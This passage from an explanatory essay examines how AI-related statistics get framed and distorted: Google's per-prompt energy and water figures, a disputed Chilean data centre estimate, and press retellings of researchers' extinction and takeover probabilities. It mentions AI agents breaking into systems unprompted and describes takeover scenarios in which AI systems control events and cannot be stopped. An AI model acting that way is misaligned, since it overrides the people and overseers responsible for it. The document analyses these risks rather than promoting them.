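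One confirmed break-in is enough to refute the claim that AI agents can't or won't attack real systems without being told to. Engineers can also use it to find which safeguard failed, and they can repair that safeguard without knowing how often it would have failed again. Even a low rate might not be reassuring, because at one break-in per million runs, 100 million runs a day would result in 100 break-ins a day.

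### Water and electricity

Critics of AI's resource use tend to quote totals, while defenders tend to quote the amount used by one prompt. The podcast episode *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) compares ChatGPT prompts with microwaving a burrito.

The most detailed figure for one prompt comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

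| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| AI chips (0.14 Wh) | Training the models |
| Ordinary processors and memory (0.06 Wh) | Data storage |
| Idle machines kept in reserve (0.02 Wh) | The internet outside Google's data centres |
| Cooling and other overhead (0.02 Wh) | The user's phone or computer |
| Water that evaporates in cooling the data centres | Water that power stations use |

Google's energy figure is more complete than many earlier ones. Counting only the active chips in its most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The largest omission from its water figure is probably the water used by power stations. Andy Masley, a writer who defends AI against environmental criticism, cites an estimate that only about 15% of the water AI consumes in the United States evaporates in data centres. If that held for Google, the full figure would be about 1.7 millilitres. Masley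 thinks the estimate for power stations is too high, because it counts evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts therefore probably underestimates total energy use.

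The same figure can make AI's use of resources look small or large, depending on whether it is given per prompt or multiplied across all prompts. One prompt uses about as much electricity as nine seconds of television. A billion prompts a day would use about as much electricity as 100,000 televisions left on constantly, plus about 260,000 litres of water a day. The figure for one prompt is useful to someone wondering whether to feel guilty about asking a question, but a town deciding whether to accept a data centre needs to know how much water it would take from the local supply.

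#### The data centre in Cerrillos

The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) divided her figure for the town's water use by its population and got about 0.2 litres per person a day, which is less than people need to drink to stay alive.

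Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres as litres, which understated the amount by a factor of 1,000. She thanked Masley, took responsibility for not checking whether the figure made sense, and corrected the book. It now says that the data centre could use more water than the population of Cerrillos.

Hao and Masley still disagree about which figures to compare. Hao uses the maximum that Google could draw, 169 litres a second, because any lower figure would be speculation and companies can later ask for more. Masley expects actual use to be much lower, since a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of its limit. He also compares Google's use with that of the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people and includes businesses.

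| Data centre's use | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum | Residents of Cerrillos, in the wrong units | 1,045 times as much |
| Permitted maximum | Residents of Cerrillos, corrected | 1.045 times as much |
| Permitted maximum | The whole water system | About 10% |
| Masley's estimate of actual use | The whole water system | About 3% |

Only the first row is an error. A planner would want the last two rows, because a water company must be able to supply the maximum but would usually supply less.

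Hao also corrected her statement that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The study she relied on gave that range for withdrawals, most of which power stations return to the source, and estimated consumption at about a tenth of that.

### What the informative rates have in common

Waymo's comparison is informative because it covers nearly the same kind of crash for Waymo's cars and for human drivers, on similar streets, over a known number of miles. Anyone can also download the crash and mileage data and repeat the calculation. Tesla blacks out almost all its descriptions of crashes, so outsiders can't do the same for FSD. Masley could also check Hao's calculation because she had printed it in the notes to her book.

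The denominator also has to suit the decision. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi needs injuries per mile, but a hospital planning for robotaxis needs the expected number of injuries in its city. Attributing a difference in outcomes to the AI also requires a comparison group that is similar in other ways. Waymo's benchmark comes fairly close to this, while OpenAI's figures have no comparison group.

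## How probabilities of extinction are used in public debate

A probability of extinction is one person's belief about a particular event, over a particular period and under particular conditions. If someone repeating it gets the event, period or conditions wrong, readers can correct the error only by checking the speaker's own words. By contrast, if a newspaper misquotes Waymo's injury rate, readers can correct it by looking up the crashes and the miles driven.

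### Two posts in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he also wrote, without giving a percentage, that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

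Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the two men separately, which shows that they made different claims.

| | Coxon | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | People who build AI | His own |
| Deadline | The end of the decade | About September 2036 |
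| Probability | None given | More than 10% |

Coxon's and Hubinger's statements were easy to confuse because Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon and repeated his phrase "earnestly believe", and both men used the word "decade". The Irish Times combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's role and deadline, attributing the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic and dating it to the next football World Cup, in 2030. Its column ended by joking that humanity's odds of still existing in 2030 are almost 90%. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over his ten years, the odds would be about 96%.

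Other reports correctly attributed the claim to Hubinger but altered it. The CBS News headline and summary left out the time period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than", and the article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post, as other outlets quote it, has no such condition. Adding it turns an unconditional forecast into a warning about what will happen if nobody acts.

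### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against harmful technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. They were citing AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents.

Harris and Raskin's arithmetic was right, because the median answer to the question about losing control of AI was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. But the question was about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and they mentioned only extinction. Because AI Impacts gave different people different versions of the question, only about 160 answered this one, so "half of AI researchers" was about 80 people. The survey's general question, which wasn't limited to loss of control, had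 a median of 5%, so someone citing it could have said that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

The claim still described people who answer such surveys fairly well, since a much larger group gave the same median answer to the same question in 2023. Newer versions of the claim have the same fault. In a list of extinction estimates, newellstreet's *On AI Doom* states that the median AI researcher "now puts it above 10%". AI Impacts' latest median on the general question was exactly 10%, and that question also covered disempowerment.

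### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the first, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover by his definition could happen without any deaths.

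He then said that no model or reference class could supply a probability, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. He felt that if we built AI as quickly as possible and in the easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the true probability was much lower, because he didn't expect us to go that fast. He called the risk under realistic policies "exceptionally high", but gave no number for it.

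HeadTopics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* reported a coin-flip chance of takeover within three years but omitted the condition attached to that estimate. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reversed the condition, presenting the same chance as the risk that remains even with effective regulation. A longer article can include both the condition and the warning about subjective opinion, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) did.

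Sympathetic listeners also changed the claim. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, put the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", a much milder assumption than building AI as fast as possible. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the original condition but changed the outcome, giving a 50% chance that things "end disastrously" rather than a 50% chance of takeover.

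The table shows what happened to each statement.

| Original | Retelling | Part lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | The Irish Times | Source and period |
| Hubinger's post | CBS News (headline and summary) | Period |
| Hubinger's post | Maxwell | "More than" dropped, condition added |
| 2022 survey | Harris and Raskin | Half the event, and who answered |
| Christiano's lecture | HeadTopics | Condition dropped, deadline added |
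| Christiano's lecture | El Diario de Sonora | Condition reversed |

Most of these cases kept the percentage but changed the words around it. Many of the changes made the claim more alarming, but Maxwell's version might have reassured readers that proper safeguards would remove the danger.

### What else a number can do

Tim Harford listed several uses of forecasts in his Financial Times column. The most common is small talk, which he compared to snack food. Forecasts also attract attention and build reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the predictions that came true. Forecasting a 10% chance of extinction is even safer for the forecaster's reputation, because survival wouldn't disprove the forecast and nobody would be left to judge it after extinction.

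Harford asked whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates starts serious conversations or helps people avoid them. He described a maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They had not considered whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops, so even a perfect forecast would not have saved the business. A probability of extinction likewise doesn't show what to prepare for. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe us out. In a CNN story republished by Scripps News, Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, argued that such vagueness is fine in casual conversation but that legislators need a chain of physical evidence.

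A probability estimate can also show which group a person belongs to. Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, was struck that AI researchers responded to Coxon by announcing their own estimates. He imagined them introducing themselves with "I'm an under 10% guy" or "I'm a 50+ guy!" He compared this to venture capital, where investors fund ten fantastical plans in the hope that one works. Marshall didn't dismiss the danger, but he wanted people to discuss disasters they can picture, such as a rogue AI that takes over the Pacific Northwest's power grid and locks everyone out.

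Finally, someone who gives a high probability of catastrophe will face questions about whether he acts as though he believes it. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* relays a complaint from the news site Futurism that people like Christiano should be doing far more to stop the industry they help to run. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) had already explained that he didn't think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but believed it could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

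The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book about prophecy and power, is harsher. She argued in The Irish Times that predictions of extinction are "all over the place because we are clueless". The article had compared a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 with the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. These figures do suggest different levels of risk, but part of the gap exists because the first covers a less extreme event and an extra century. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless.

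She added that panic over forecasts increases the danger, because frightened people become paralysed or hand power to those who promise safety. This claim is plausible but untested. One known response to Hubinger's post was more constructive. According to Gaydio, the British politician Darren Jones cited it in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

### Evidence and conjecture about motives

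A few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a possible value of $2 trillion, Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Véliz suspected that some people might make such forecasts partly as a marketing strategy. Neither offered evidence about what Hubinger intended.

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have had to stay for six before his shares vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. He also insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as claiming that senior people tone down their fears for the press and are more frightened in private. That is first-hand testimony, but outsiders can't check it. His lost shares also aren't evidence about Hubinger, who stayed.

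Geoffrey Hinton gave similar figures after leaving Google, long before Anthropic planned to sell shares, which is weak evidence against the theory that such figures are marketing. But people can both believe a warning and profit from it. Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo also said it would be cynical to consider only that motive.

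A speaker's motives matter more when they give a personal probability of extinction than when they report a count, which other people can check by counting again. Listeners have to rely on the speaker's honesty and judgement for the probability, so it is reasonable to ask what the speaker stands to gain. A selfish motive would be a reason to give the number less weight, but not to conclude that the danger is small.

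### The case for giving a number

Coxon's post gives no probability, and its statement that "It could kill us all" is true whether the chance is 90% or one in a billion. Hubinger's "more than 10%" rules out the small probabilities. Marshall's wording has the same problem as Coxon's. He called extinction an unhelpful way to think about AI "even if it is a very real risk", and his readers can't tell whether he meant one in ten or one in ten thousand.

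Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In a footnote to his September statement, he defended the numbers as a way to communicate "roughly how big I think the problem is", without claiming that a model had produced them.

A person can also imply a number without stating it. Christiano told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. About a quarter of Canadians die of cancer, so an AI accident would need more than about a 20% chance of killing each person to rank first. A listener could work this out and challenge the claim, but that would have been easier if Christiano had stated the figure.

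People can also track how an estimate changes over time. According to Infobae, Christiano said in November that he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though his data were weak. It is harder to track how his estimates of the probability of disaster have changed.

| Date | Event | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
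| 2023 | AI takeover with many or most humans dead (Stiripesurse's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine*) | None given | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year, all things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same | Three years, all things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | If we build AI as fast and easily as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Misaligned AI stops people living normally (Dir.bg) | One year | Perhaps 20% |

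His one-year figures of 4% and, two months later, 20% aren't directly comparable, because the 20% also covers collateral damage that could leave people in control. He may have become more worried, but the fivefold difference doesn't measure by how much.

### Dropping p(doom) or splitting it

Some of the strongest objections to p(doom) come from people who take the danger seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Isaac King have both argued against using the term. An alternative is to give two separate probabilities, the chance that somebody builds advanced AI by a certain date and the chance of catastrophe if they do.

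Two people can give the same probability of extinction, or p(doom), while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose Ann is certain that superintelligence will arrive within 20 years and thinks it would be 10% likely to kill us. Bob thinks it is 20% likely to arrive in that time, but 50% likely to kill us if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 10%. If a laboratory then convincingly announces that it will have superintelligence next year, Ann's p(doom) stays at 10% and Bob's rises to 50%. They should also disagree about policy now, since Bob has more reason to want a ban on building it.

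Splitting the probability also helps people who are trying to prevent extinction. A campaigner who expects to win a treaty should give a low overall probability, but that might convince the public that no treaty is necessary. She can avoid this by giving the risk with and without the treaty. If those were 10% and 50%, the treaty would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points, and a voter could weigh that against its drawbacks.

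The two-part split isn't enough, because the risk from advanced AI depends on how people build it. Christiano's coin-flip estimate applied only to the fastest and easiest path, and he gave no matching figure for a careful one. His lecture also shows the main drawback of conditional probabilities, which is that journalists drop the conditions. A speaker could reduce this problem by putting the condition first: "If we race, I think it's a coin flip. If we slow down, I think it's one in ten."

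Dropping numbers would end the ritual Harford dislikes, but people would go back to phrases like "could" and "very real risk". It makes more sense to stop asking strangers for their p(doom) at parties than to stop researchers from giving a probability for a defined event.

### Which numbers are performative

Hubinger's exact figure probably mattered little to most newspaper readers, who learned from it roughly how large he thinks the danger is. "More than 5%" would have produced much the same headlines, and Jones could have written the same letter, though "more than 0.1%" might not have had the same effect. He was wise to give a lower bound instead of a point estimate such as 13%.

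Christiano's pair of September estimates is more useful, even if neither number is exact, because it shows how the risk is spread over time. A 4% risk in the first year and 15% over three years means that the risk averages about 6% a year in the second and third years. If he had said 12% and 15%, most of the risk would have fallen in the first year, and a treaty that takes two years to negotiate would come too late to prevent it.

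People can also quote low numbers for effect. Someone who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% as a reason to relax should be able to say what figure would worry them, because if they would be just as relaxed at 4%, the number isn't their reason. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 32 million deaths on average, so it isn't obviously reassuring. Harford reported the AI forecasters' low figures but left readers to decide whether they were comforting. When AI Impacts found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, newspapers treated it as a warning.

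### Would 2% and 17% lead to different policies?

That depends on the policy's downsides. Two examples with invented figures illustrate this. A testing programme costs $10 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by 1% of its current level. A ten-year delay in AI development halves the risk but postpones medical advances that would have saved 300 million lives.

| Risk of extinction | Testing: cost per life saved | Delay: lives saved minus lives lost |
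|---|---|---|
| 17% | $700 | +405 million |
| 2% | $6,000 | −217 million |
| 0.38% | $32,000 | −284 million |
| One in a million | $120 million | −300 million |

American regulators will spend over $10 million to prevent a death, so by their standard the testing is well worth its cost whether the risk is 17%, 2% or even 0.38%. It stops being worthwhile only below about 1 in 80,000. People whose estimates are all well above that don't need to settle their differences before approving the programme. They should ask whether testing would reduce the risk by a hundredth.

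The delay, by contrast, prevents more deaths than it causes only if the risk is above about 7%, so someone who puts the risk at 2% should oppose it and someone who puts it at 17% should support it. This assumes that the delay halves the risk. If it reduced the risk by only a twentieth, it would be a mistake even at 17%. Counting future generations, who would never be born if we died out, could justify the delay even at 2%.

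Under the original assumptions, though, Hubinger's "more than 10%" would support the delay and 5% would not. So the figure, though mostly performative in a headline, could determine whether a government that trusted it chose to delay.
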